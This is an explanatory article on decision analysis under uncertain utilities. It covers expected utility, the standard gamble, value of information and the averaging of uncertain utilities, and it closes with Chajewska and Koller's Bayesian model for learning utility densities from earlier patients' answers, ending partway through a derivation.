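# Uncertain utilities in decision analysis: probability distributions over what a person wants

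## Expected utility and why a person's utilities may be uncertain

Decision analysis is the practice of helping people choose under uncertainty by assigning numbers to how probable each outcome is and to how much the person wants it, which is called its utility. In the standard method, the analyst treats the utilities as known once the person has answered some questions about them, so all the uncertainty is about which outcome will occur. A smaller literature, which began in economics in the 1970s and grew through medical computing, treats the utilities as uncertain too and gives them their own probability distribution.

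A patient with a chronic condition, H, can either live with it or have an operation that restores full health with probability 0.75 and otherwise kills the patient. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the operation has an expected utility of 0.75. Nobody is sure how bad H is for this patient, and its utility is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The patient does better to live with H if its utility is 0.9, but to have the operation if it is 0.5.

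### Expected utility

Those two verdicts come from the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the person chooses act $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. Surgery has an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. Living with H leads to H for certain, so its expected utility is the utility of H, and the decision depends on whether that is above or below 0.75.

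Utility in this sense is not a quantity of pleasure. Contemporary decision theorists typically read it as a measure of preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, and their warrant for doing so is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem concerns preferences among lotteries, meaning prospects that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities; the operation is one. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out, the preferences have to meet four conditions:

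- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of chances of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the person likes B at least as much as A, then mixing each of them with the same chance of some third thing leaves that order as it was.

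If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. In the early 1950s, Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate Independence without seeming irrational, so the theorem is better read as a standard of consistency than as a description of how people choose. For uncertain utilities, the most problematic condition is Completeness.

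The theorem doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the utility scale. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding any constant gives new numbers that represent the same preferences. For instance, if death is set at 1 and full health at 5, a utility of 0.9 for H becomes 4.6, a utility of 0.5 becomes 3, and surgery comes out at 4. The advice is the same as before for both values of H. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The relative size of the gaps between utilities stays the same, so if H has utility 0.9 on the original scale, it is nine tenths of the way from death to full health on every scale.

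Choosing by expected utility requires more than a ranking of the outcomes. The patient ranks full health first, H second and death last whether H is worth 0.9 or 0.5, yet the best choice differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose staying dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home 4. If the three values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4.

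Because the zero and unit of a utility function can be chosen freely, the same function can describe two people who agree on every preference, including those over lotteries, even if one finds the best outcome wonderful and the other finds it merely the least bad. In the patient example, both candidate utility functions set full health at 1 and death at 0. This implicitly assumes that the difference between full health and death matters equally under both, which decision theorists dispute.

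### Measuring a utility with the standard gamble

Continuity implies that some mixture of full health and death is exactly as good as H. The standard gamble finds that mixture by asking the person. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a typical medical wording. The interviewer describes the condition, then asks whether the patient would take an experimental drug that is needed only once, cures with probability *p*, and otherwise causes a painless death.

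The drug has an expected utility of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so the patient is indifferent when *p* equals the utility of H. Suppose that utility is 0.9. The patient then takes the drug at *p* = 0.99 and refuses it at *p* = 0.8. A patient for whom H is worth only 0.5 would still accept the drug at *p* = 0.6.

Interviewers usually approach the indifference point in steps. They may lower the chance of full health a little at a time (titration) or alternate between high and low values (the ping-pong method). *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* describes both methods. Health economists still use the standard gamble. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* applied it in the United Kingdom to seizures in glioma, a type of brain tumour, partly because its researchers thought risk would be easier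 to weigh than days of life when seizures are short and intermittent.

The patient's operation is itself a standard gamble with *p* at 0.75, so one truthful answer at that value would settle the decision. Few real decisions can be settled with one question. Chajewska and Koller (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, a conference paper from 2000 with a later online copy, studied prenatal testing, where an outcome combines the type of test, the health of the fetus, a possible loss of the pregnancy, what the parents know and whether a later pregnancy succeeds. That makes 108 outcomes, or 66 after the researchers removed the very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, so a full set would take more than six hours of questions about hypothetical miscarriages and terminations. An adviser who cannot ask all these questions has to act on incomplete knowledge of the utilities.

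### Four sources of uncertainty

In the prenatal case, the adviser is uncertain about what the client wants, an ordinary fact that the client herself may know perfectly well. Clinicians have often handled this uncertainty by using one "universal" utility function for everyone. Chajewska and colleagues attribute the uniform recommendation of prenatal testing for women over 35 to this practice. In their own analysis, the best course depended considerably on how a woman regarded a miscarriage and the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. An adviser can reduce uncertainty about a client's utilities by asking questions or finding out what similar people have said.

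Questions help less when the person has never experienced the outcome. A patient who has not lived with H may be as unsure of its utility as the doctor is. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, collects everyday cases: test drives, free samples, and rewards that will arrive only when the person is older and in different circumstances. Houlding also cites Herbert Simon's remark that an organism does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some, and asks why anyone would test-drive a car if they already knew their preference for it. The test drive is not quite decisive as an example, because it also reveals facts about the car, such as a stiff clutch, which are hard to separate from facts about the driver's tastes. Houlding's banana example is clearer. A shopper who has eaten many apples but no bananas can look at a banana, smell it and ask friends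 about it, and still not know which fruit they would prefer. Houlding assumes that the shopper has a true preference all along, which they are not free to choose, and that only their beliefs about it change.

A patient may also have a definite utility for H but report the wrong number, because the question is strange and the difference between a 10% and a 12% risk of death is hard to feel. Chajewska and colleagues expect answers to be most reliable far from the indifference point and least reliable right beside it, where the interviewer most needs reliable answers. Chajewska and Koller model each recorded utility as the person's underlying utility plus a random error. Averaging the answers to repeated or differently worded questions can then reduce the error.

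The last possibility is that the patient has no settled preference. Completeness requires the patient to have a view on every comparison, including H against each possible gamble between health and death. If "preference" just means a disposition to choose, the patient meets this requirement automatically, since they will end up doing one thing or the other. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another, and a person may not have formed such a judgement. The encyclopedia's example is whether it is better for two more people to become literate or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Many hold that a rational person need not have an answer. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, do require that a person could fill the gaps without breaking the other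 conditions. On that understanding, 0.9 and 0.5 might both be permissible ways of completing the patient's preferences, and it is hard to say what a probability of one half for each would be a probability of.

The main views on uncertain utilities differ partly because their proponents have different sources of uncertainty in mind. Those who work with averages or densities usually picture an adviser who is unsure of a client's utilities. A theory of learning one's own tastes applies only to a person who has tastes but has not yet discovered them. People who replace the density with a set of utility functions often have in mind preferences that are not settled at all. Those who use the distribution to describe a population may not be considering any one person's uncertainty.

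Early work covers both people who are unsure of their own utilities and advisers who are unsure of someone else's. In 1975 Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed a theory of adaptive utility, in which a person starts out unsure of their own utility function and revises their beliefs about it through experience. Houlding notes that the theory received little development for decades afterwards. Jimison (2013), *A Representation of Uncertainty to Aid Insight into Decision Models*, focuses on the adviser's problem and dates from the late 1980s, despite the year on its online copy. Jimison's program helped cardiologists and patients with angina, which is chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart. It started with a wide distribution for the utility of living with angina and narrowed it using facts about the patient, such as whether they led a sedentary or an active life. Jimison and co-workers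 published further work on patient-specific models in 1992. In 2000 Chajewska and Koller argued in general terms that an analyst can treat a utility like any other unknown quantity and learn its distribution from a database of other people's answers.

### Densities, priors and the value of information

Giving H only two possible values keeps the arithmetic short. More realistically, the doctor would allow any value between 0 and 1 and describe their beliefs with a probability density, a curve under which the area over any interval is the probability that the utility lies there. The doctor's density before hearing from the patient is called the prior. After the patient answers a question, the doctor revises the prior using Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to values that made the answer more likely. The revised density is called the posterior.

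Suppose H has only two candidate values, the doctor asks about the drug at *p* = 0.75, and patients give the answer that fits their true utility nine times out of ten. If the patient refuses the drug, the probability that H is worth 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the average utility of H rises from 0.7 to 0.86.

How much is such a question worth? The value of information is the amount by which the expected utility of the best choice rises, on average over the possible answers, if the person learns the answer before choosing:

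$$VOI = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_A \mathbb{E}[U(A)\mid \text{answer}]\Big] - \max_A \mathbb{E}[U(A)]$$

If the doctor asks nothing, H has an average utility of 0.7, so surgery is the better choice at 0.75. (For a single choice, expected utility theory lets the average stand in for the unknown utility.) If the doctor could learn the utility of H for certain, half the time it would be 0.9 and the patient would keep the condition, and half the time it would be 0.5 and the patient would have surgery. The expected utility would then be 0.825, the average of 0.9 and 0.75, so perfect information is worth 0.075. On a scale from death to full health, this equals an extra 7.5 percentage points on the chance of a cure. The question that gets a misleading answer one time in ten raises the expected utility to 0.805, so it is worth 0.055.

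No question has a negative value in this sense, because the doctor can always ignore the answer. Many questions have a value of zero. For example, if the operation succeeded 95% of the time, surgery would be the better choice at either utility, so learning the truth about H would not change the choice.

Some analysts instead measure the value of information in money, as the most a person should pay for the answer (the buying price). The two measures can rank two questions differently. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* considers decisions about money that share one utility function, and proves that the rise in expected utility and the buying price rank sources of information identically across all such decisions only if utility is a straight-line function of money. For a patient choosing between health states, the rise in expected utility is the natural measure.

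### Two meanings of "utility density"

A utility density is a probability density over the values that a person's utility might take. Abbas uses a similar term for something else. *An Information Theory For Preferences* scales a utility curve over money so that it runs from 0 at the worst amount to 1 at the best. The curve then has the mathematical properties of a cumulative probability distribution, so its slope is never negative and integrates to one. Abbas calls this slope a "utility density function". *Maximum Entropy Utility* (Abbas, 2006) uses the idea to assign utilities from partial information about preferences, and *Utility function estimation* (2007) extends the approach.

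A slope of this kind can exist even when a person knows all their utilities exactly. For example, someone whose utility rises in a straight line from $0 to $100,000 has a flat utility density in Abbas's sense. Abbas's curve has amounts of money on its horizontal axis, while the patient's has possible utilities of one outcome, H, and is higher where those utilities are more probable.

The confusion arises easily because Abbas's first paper also contains a density like the patient's. When an analyst knows only how a person ranks some outcomes, Abbas spreads probability evenly over all the sets of utilities consistent with that ranking. For full health, H and death, this gives a flat density for the utility of H between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. A doctor who knew only the ranking and used this density would recommend surgery, accepting a one-in-four chance that the patient's utility for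 H was above 0.75, which would make the operation a mistake.

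## The view that an average utility is enough

With Abbas's flat density, the doctor recommends surgery only because the density's average, 0.5, is below 0.75. Any other density with that average would lead to the same recommendation. This is the main argument for leaving standard decision analysis as it is. When a person has one choice to make and cannot learn more about their utilities first, the analyst can replace each uncertain utility with its average and proceed as usual.

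### Why the spread drops out

Suppose the patient may have any of several utility functions, and the doctor gives each function $u$ a probability $P(u)$. Under each one, an act $A$ has an ordinary expected utility. Averaging those expected utilities over the possible functions gives what Boutilier (2003) calls expected expected utility:

$$EEU(A) = \sum_u P(u) \sum_o P_A(o)\,u(o)$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference to the total. The chance of each outcome, $P_A(o)$, is the same whichever utility function is the true one, so it can move outside the sum over utility functions:

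$$EEU(A) = \sum_o P_A(o) \Big[\sum_u P(u)\,u(o)\Big] = \sum_o P_A(o)\,\bar{u}(o)$$

The term in square brackets, $\bar{u}(o)$, is the mean utility of outcome $o$. Expected expected utility is therefore ordinary expected utility with mean utilities in place of known ones. If the doctor uses a continuous density, an integral replaces the sum over $u$ and the result is the same.

This is why the patient's mean utility of 0.7 for H was enough to favour surgery, which has a utility of 0.75. Looking at the two cases separately gives the same answer. If H is worth 0.9, surgery leaves the patient 0.15 worse off, and if H is worth 0.5, surgery leaves the patient 0.25 better off. The two cases are equally likely, so surgery is ahead by 0.05 on average. A doctor who was sure that H was worth 0.7 would give the same advice, and so would a doctor who thought H had a 70% chance of being as good as full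 health and a 30% chance of being as bad as death.

The mean utility can differ from the most likely one. Suppose H is worth 0.8 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 with probability 0.2. Its mean utility is 0.68, so the doctor should recommend surgery, even though four in five such patients would be better off living with H. The fifth has much more to gain from surgery than the other four have to lose.

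Chajewska and colleagues describe the averaging result as easy and well known, and it saves a good deal of work in problems like theirs. A woman's utilities for the various outcomes that involve a child with Down's syndrome probably rise and fall together, so a full description of the doctor's uncertainty would have to include those correlations. But the doctor can ignore them when choosing a strategy, because the standard calculation needs only the mean utility of each outcome. This holds even for strategies with several steps, such as a prenatal test followed by a decision about termination, provided that nothing the doctor learns along the way bears on the woman's utilities.

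The standard gamble suggests that even a cautious patient need not rate an option lower because its utility is so uncertain. If H is worth 0.9, it is as good as a 90% chance of full health with death as the alternative, and if it is worth 0.5, it is as good as a 50% chance. Not knowing which is like facing a coin toss between those two gambles, which gives a 70% chance of full health overall, compared with 75% for the operation. A patient who accepts the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions has no reason to treat a 70% chance differently because it came about in two stages. The patient's dislike of risk is already in the utilities, because the standard gamble measures them by the risks the patient would take, so a further penalty for spread would count it twice. Houlding makes a similar comparison with statistics, where an analyst who is unsure of a probability gives it a probability distribution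 of its own. The argument assumes that the two utility functions share a scale, and Boutilier warns that expected expected utility is sensitive to how each function is represented.

The same reasoning applies to a patient who is unsure of their own utility for H. Suppose the patient thinks it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. If they reason consistently, they will accept the experimental drug when the chance of a cure is above 0.7 and refuse it when the chance is below 0.7. The interviewer would record a utility of 0.7 without finding out that the patient was in doubt. The standard method has then already measured the average, so no correction is needed for a single choice. Houlding argues more generally that, given a person's beliefs about their own tastes and utilities on a common scale, the averaged function is the only one that fits their preferences among acts, apart from the choice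 of zero and unit. It is in effect the person's utility function for that decision. Houlding's thesis is about sequences of decisions, and he accepts that for a single decision the theory gives the same advice as the classical one.

### Handling doubt by sensitivity analysis

Early texts of decision analysis take this approach, using one utility function per person with no distribution over it. In a 1968 article reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard divides an analysis into three phases. In the first, the analyst builds a model of the problem and moves each variable through its plausible range, perhaps from its 10th to its 90th percentile, while holding the others fixed. In the second, the analyst assigns probability distributions to the variables that made a difference and represents the person's attitude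 to risk with a single utility curve. In the third, the analyst calculates the value of information about each uncertain variable. These variables are facts about the world that the person cannot control.

Howard's article also gives a reason why an analyst may not need to measure the utility curve at all. If, for every sum, one investment is more likely than another to return more than that sum, everyone who prefers more money to less should choose it, whatever the shape of their curve. Howard calls this stochastic dominance.

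For problems with several conflicting goals, Keeney and Sicherman's *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives* (1975) follows much the same plan. The analyst assesses one utility function and ranks the alternatives by its expected value. To gain confidence in the result, the analyst then varies the parameters of both the probabilities and the utility function to see how the ranking changes. Keeney and Sicherman wrote their program partly because analysts at the time had no efficient way to do this. Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) addresses a "confused decision maker" who needs to probe their own feelings about hard trade-offs. This approach treats doubt about a utility as a reason to think harder about it and to check whether it matters.

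The patient's best choice changes when the utility of H passes 0.75, so the doctor can check whether the range of plausible utilities includes that value. A doctor who is confident that the utility is between 0.8 and 0.95 can recommend living with H. If the range is 0.5 to 0.9, it includes 0.75, and the doctor has to decide how much weight to give the values on each side. The doctor can check those weights in the same way. If 0.9 and 0.5 are the only candidates, the mean is above 0.75 only if the probability of 0.9 is more than 62.5%. A doctor who thinks the two are roughly equally likely doesn't need an exact probability, because any figure near 50% is below that threshold.

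A chapter by Owen and Engle in Howard and Matheson's collection applies the method to a value that nobody wanted to state. In their example, which is fictional but based on a real case, a company had to decide whether to replace the asbestos insulation in a plant with 2,000 workers. The company's lawyers warned against putting a dollar value on the health effects, so the analyst instead worked out how the best choice depended on what the company would spend to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a worker's death. The company should replace all the insulation if that amount was $5 or more, and leave it alone if the amount was less than $1. Many other companies were willing to spend between $1 and $10, so the $5 threshold was well inside the plausible range and the calculation could not settle the decision by itself. The managers chose replacement because they didn't want to be accused of undervaluing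 workers' lives and could not accept even a small chance of as many as 100 cases of lung cancer.

Varying one number at a time can also miss a change in the best choice. Suppose the doctor's best estimate of the utility of H is 0.7, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 0.74, and the best estimate of the operation's chance of success is 0.75, with a plausible range of 0.71 to 0.8. If either number moves through its range while the other stays at its best estimate, surgery is always better. But if H is worth 0.74 and the operation succeeds only 71% of the time, living with H is better. Howard recognises this problem in his article and recommends moving several variables together when an analyst suspects that they interact, though the number of combinations grows quickly.

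In *A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention*, a 1987 workshop paper later put online, Heckerman and Jimison (2013) agree that sensitivity analysis works well for one variable but becomes hard to display or understand for many. Simple upper and lower bounds don't solve this problem, because they give little idea of how strongly the decision depends on each quantity. Heckerman and Jimison prefer to give the uncertain quantities rough distributions, which also let the analyst compare the value of further assessment with its cost. They still regard this as an application of standard theory.

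Heckerman and Jimison also describe what it means to be unsure of a number. In their example, a man cannot say how likely his football team is to win, because the answer depends on whether the star player is suspended, whether the pitch is wet and whether the players will get a bonus. He can estimate how likely each of the eight combinations is, and the probability of a win in each, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. The average, weighted by how likely each combination is, is 0.53. That is enough for him to decide on an even-money bet of $5,000, which has an expected gain of $300. They say that a similar procedure works for preferences. A patient who can't put a utility on H might be able to do so once the doctor asks separately about living with H while still able to work and living with H after giving up work.

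### When tastes and events are connected

When a utility depends on circumstances, the analyst has to check whether those circumstances also affect which outcome occurs. The derivation above moved $P_A(o)$ outside the sum by assuming that it was the same under every utility function. That step is invalid if the probability of an outcome depends on which utility function the person has.

For example, suppose that a ticket gets its holder an ice cream on hot days and nothing on cold days, and that hot and cold days are equally likely. Ice cream has a utility of 1 to the holder on hot days and 0 on cold days, and getting nothing has a utility of 0. The ticket therefore yields 1 on hot days and 0 on cold days, so its expected utility is 0.5. An analyst who multiplies the mean utility of ice cream (0.5) by the chance of getting one (0.5) will value the ticket at only 0.25. If the holder is offered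 a sure alternative worth 0.4, the holder should keep the ticket, but the analyst would advise giving it up. The difference of 0.25 between the two valuations is the covariance between getting an ice cream and wanting one, which measures how much the two vary together.

The correct calculation uses the mean utility of each outcome given that the outcome has occurred:

$$EEU(A) = \sum_o P_A(o)\;\mathbb{E}[U(o)\mid o, A]$$

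A ticket holder who gets an ice cream always gets it on a hot day, so the relevant mean utility is 1. Analysts can get the same result by treating "ice cream on a hot day" and "ice cream on a cold day" as separate outcomes, each with its own utility. Houlding notes the link with state-dependent utility, the part of decision theory that covers rewards whose value varies with the state of the world.

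The connection can also come from someone else predicting what the person wants. Houlding imagines a visitor choosing between a shop that sells only chocolate cake and one that sells either carrot cake or sponge. If the owner of the second shop is good at guessing what the day's customers will like, a visitor who would prefer carrot cake is more likely to find it there. If the visitor is equally likely to prefer either cake, the preferred cake is worth 1 and the other 0, and the owner always guesses right, then the second shop is worth 1. Averaging the utility of each cake separately would value the shop at only 0.5, below a chocolate cake worth 0.8.

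In medicine, the severity of a disease may affect both how bad it is to live with and how well a treatment works. Suppose that H is equally likely to be mild, with a utility of 0.9, or severe, with a utility of 0.5, and that a harmless drug cures all the mild cases and none of the severe ones. Half the time the drug leads to full health and half the time it leaves severe H, so it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Separate averaging uses 0.7 for the utility of H and values the drug at 0.85. An operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death is worth 0.8, so it is better than the drug, but the faulty calculation would reject it. The error here favours the drug, the option whose value depends on the uncertain utility, because the people left with H are the ones for whom it is worst.

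This error doesn't affect the original choice between surgery and living with H. Surgery leads only to full health or death, whose utilities are fixed at 1 and 0, and living with H leads to H for certain. Even if surgery worked better in mild cases, its overall chance of success and the mean utility of H would still be enough to choose between them. The error arises only when the analyst is unsure both whether an outcome will happen and what it would be worth.

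### Averaging utilities and averaging parameters

In decisions about money, analysts usually assume that the utility curve has a certain shape and estimate the one or two numbers that fix it, which is easier than asking for the utility of each sum. Howard's 1968 article gives a common justification for the exponential shape, based on the certain equivalent of a gamble, which is the sure sum that the person finds exactly as good. If adding the same amount to every prize always raises the certain equivalent by that amount, the curve must be a straight line or an exponential, and a single number, the risk aversion coefficient, describes it. Howard doubts that many people would want to follow this rule in every case, but finds the curve very useful.

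With a utility of 0 for $0 and 1 for $100, the exponential curve with risk aversion coefficient $a$ is

$$u(x) = \frac{1-e^{-ax}}{1-e^{-100a}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad u(50) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-50a}}$$

As $a$ approaches 0, the curve approaches a straight line and the utility of $50 approaches 0.5. A larger $a$ means a stronger dislike of risk and a higher utility for a sure $50.

Suppose a client is equally likely to be indifferent to risk, with $a$ = 0, or strongly averse to it, with $a$ = 0.08. The utility of $50 is then either 0.5 or 0.982, with a mean of 0.741. Averaging the coefficients instead gives $a$ = 0.04 and a utility of 0.881. If the client can choose between $50 for certain and an 80% chance of $100, the gamble has a utility of 0.8 whatever the value of $a$, because the utilities of $0 and $100 are fixed at 0 and 1. The client should therefore gamble, since 0.8 is more than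 0.741, but an analyst who averaged the coefficients would recommend the sure $50.

The discrepancy arises because the utility of $50 rises steeply with $a$ at first and then levels off just below 1. Increasing $a$ from 0 to 0.04 adds 0.381 to the utility, while increasing it from 0.04 to 0.08 adds only 0.101. The midpoint coefficient, 0.04, therefore gives a utility well above the average of the utilities at 0 and 0.08, and an analyst who uses it treats the client as more cautious than the evidence warrants.

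No other coefficient would fix this completely, because the average of a straight line and an exponential curve is neither linear nor exponential. Under the averaged curve, an even chance of $0 or $50 has a certain equivalent of about $12. Adding $50 to both prizes raises the certain equivalent to about $74, an increase of $62. This breaks Howard's rule, which both of the client's possible utility functions obey exactly. An analyst who wants to use mean utilities has to keep either the averaged curve or the list of curves and their probabilities.

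Averaging parameters gives the correct mean utility when utility is linear in them. In the additive form that Keeney and Sicherman use, the utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of scores on separate attributes, such as cost and safety. If the scores are known and only the weights are uncertain, the mean weights give the correct mean utilities. Their multiplicative form, which lets attributes reinforce or substitute for one another, adds a constant that depends nonlinearly on the weights. With three or more attributes, averaging the weights can therefore give incorrect mean utilities, just as averaging the risk aversion coefficients can.

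## The view that utilities have a probability density: learning it from other people's answers

An adviser who works with mean utilities needs a way to estimate them, and cannot work out from a mean alone how much another question would help. In 2000 Chajewska and Koller proposed using earlier clients' utilities to estimate a probability density, which describes how the utility of an outcome varies from person to person. Medical centres were already collecting patients' utilities for studies of new treatments, so an adviser could use those records. The estimated density is then the prior for the next client.

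Chajewska and Koller treat a patient's utilities like other facts about her that the doctor cannot observe directly. A doctor who doesn't know whether a fetus has Down's syndrome starts from the frequency among mothers of the same age and revises that estimate when a test result arrives. In their view, the same methods apply to the mother's utility for a miscarriage. They accept that utilities are harder to learn about, because an analyst can ask an expert how accurate a test is, but nobody is an expert on what a new client wants.

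Frequencies among earlier clients are a good guide to a new client only if she resembles a random draw from the same population. A doctor can reasonably assume this without any relevant information about her, but not after learning that she is close to a child with Down's syndrome. Practitioners cited by Chajewska and colleagues say that such women tend to rate the birth of an affected child lower than others do. The 2000 model cannot use facts like this, though both papers list including them as a possible extension.

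### Splitting a utility function into parts

Of the five attributes that make up a prenatal outcome, the test, the loss of the pregnancy and the parents' knowledge have three possible values each, and the health of the fetus and the success of a later pregnancy have two. A Gaussian density, the familiar bell curve extended to many quantities at once, would need 108 means and 5,886 variances and covariances to describe the 108 utilities. No database of patients is large enough for that. Chajewska and Koller therefore write the utility function as a sum of smaller functions, or subutilities, each of which depends on only a few attributes:

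$$u(x) = \sum_i u_i(c_i)$$

Here $x$ is a complete outcome and $c_i$ is the part of it that concerns the $i$-th group of attributes.

The simplest version, which gives every attribute its own subutility, is often too simple. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995 conference paper, online copy 2013) describes someone for whom being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, healthy but poor 2, wealthy but ill 1, and neither 0. Health adds 2 if the person is poor and 4 if they are wealthy, so no sum of a health score and a wealth score fits. The person also cares whether health and wealth occur together. An even chance of both or neither is worth 2.5, while a gamble that makes all four combinations equally likely is worth only 2, although both gambles give a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth.

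Pregnancy has the same feature. After a miscarriage, a woman usually hopes to conceive again, but Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (2013, originally 1998) point out in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* that we can't assume this about a woman who has not miscarried. The loss of the pregnancy and the success of a later one therefore belong in the same subutility. The loss may also need to share a subutility with the health of the fetus, in which case the two groups overlap.

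Decision theorists call a utility function generalized additive if it is a sum of subutilities over overlapping groups of attributes. Bacchus and Grove prove that a person's utilities have this form exactly when the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to the combinations of attribute values within each group. They doubt that an analyst could establish this indifference by asking, because the condition covers so many gambles. With three attributes and a subutility for each pair, there is no simpler independence condition to test. Chajewska and Koller instead infer the groups from the database.

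Chajewska and Koller express each subutility as a weighted sum of fixed functions. For an attribute with two values, such as a later pregnancy, one function equals 1 for success and −1 for failure, and its coefficient is half the difference that success makes to the utility. Products of these functions represent interactions. If the groups pair knowledge with test, test with fetal health, fetal health with loss, and loss with later pregnancy, the whole utility function has 19 coefficients: one constant, eight for single attributes and ten for interactions. Nineteen suitably chosen, error-free answers would determine all 108 utilities. The interview would take about two hours at ten outcomes an hour, and Chajewska and Koller recommend a few redundant questions at the end to check that the decomposition suits the client.

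### Hidden types and noisy answers

The model assumes that the population consists of a few types of people, and that nobody observes who belongs to which. Each type $t$ has its own way of grouping the attributes and its own Gaussian over the coefficients. A person's stated utilities follow from three steps:

$$P(t)=\theta_t, \qquad w \mid t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad u = A_t w + \varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_t^2 I)$$

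A share $\theta_t$ of the population belongs to type $t$. The coefficients $w$ of a person of that type vary around the mean $\mu_t$, with covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$. The matrix $A_t$ turns coefficients into utilities, and the interview adds an independent error with variance $\sigma_t^2$ to each utility.

When a new client gives her answers, the adviser looks for the coefficients that minimise

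$$E(w) = \frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\lVert A_t w - u\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2}(w-\mu_t)^{\top}\Sigma_t^{-1}(w-\mu_t)$$

The first term grows as the coefficients fit her answers less well. The second grows as they move away from the average for her type, measured against how much people of that type differ. The minimum has a closed form:

$$\hat{w}_t = \Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma_t^2}A_t^{\top}A_t + \Sigma_t^{-1}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma_t^2}A_t^{\top}u + \Sigma_t^{-1}\mu_t\Big)$$

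With a single outcome, this is a weighted average of the client's answer and the group mean, where each weight is one divided by a variance. Suppose people of the patient's type give H an average utility of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the patient states 0.9. If the answer has a standard error of 0.05, it gets a weight of 400 and the mean gets 100, so the estimate is 0.84. If the standard error is 0.2, the weights are 25 and 100, and the estimate is 0.66. The operation is worth 0.75, so the same answer should lead the doctor to recommend living with H in the first case and surgery in the second. Statisticians call this movement toward the group mean "shrinkage".

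One answer can also shift the estimated utility of an outcome the adviser never asked about. Suppose that pain and poor mobility each lower utility by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two losses. A patient says that pain alone would lower their utility by 0.4, and answers have a standard error of 0.1. The estimated loss from pain rises to 0.3, and the estimated loss from poor mobility rises to 0.25, because people who mind one tend to mind the other. If the total loss is the sum of the two, having both conditions has a utility of 0.45 for this patient, compared with 0.6 for the average patient.

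With several types, the adviser repeats the calculation for each and weights the types by how well they explain the answers. Chajewska and Koller describe picking the most probable combination of type and coefficients as the most basic use of the model, but this can lead to the wrong choice of act. Suppose two equally common types value H at 0.9 and 0.5 on average, and the spread within each type and the error of answers are both 0.1. A patient who states 0.72 is of the first type with probability 0.6. The estimate of their utility for H is 0.81 if they are of the first type and 0.61 if they are of the second. The most probable combination gives 0.81, which favours living with H, but the mean over both types is 0.73, which favours surgery. The mean is the right figure for a single choice, and the companion paper by Chajewska and colleagues uses it.

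### Fitting the types and choosing the groups

The database contains stated utilities but no types or coefficients. Chajewska and Koller estimate both with expectation-maximization, which starts from a guess about the types and alternates between two steps.

In the first step, the current guess gives each woman $j$ in the database a probability $\pi_{tj}$ of belonging to each type. It also gives a Gaussian over the coefficients she would have as a member of that type, with mean $m_{tj}$ and covariance $V_{tj}$. In the second step, the analyst recalculates each type's mean and scatter and counts every woman in proportion to her probability of belonging to it:

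$$\bar{w}_t = \frac{\sum_j \pi_{tj}\, m_{tj}}{\sum_j \pi_{tj}}, \qquad S_t = \sum_j \pi_{tj}\Big[(m_{tj}-\bar{w}_t)(m_{tj}-\bar{w}_t)^{\top} + V_{tj}\Big]$$

The term $V_{tj}$ accounts for the uncertainty in the women's coefficients. Without it, the formula would understate how much people differ. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

The estimates for a type with few members could be absurd, so the analyst also puts a prior on each type's mean and covariance. The prior changes the estimated mean as if imaginary women had been added to the data. If the prior counts as five women with a mean of 0.7, and 15 real women average 0.5, the new estimate is 0.55.

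The analyst must also choose the groups of attributes, and a decomposition with more coefficients can always fit the database at least as closely. Chajewska and Koller therefore score each structure $s$ by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the parameter values $\psi$ that the structure allows:

$$P(D \mid s) = \int P(D \mid \psi, s)\,P(\psi \mid s)\,d\psi$$

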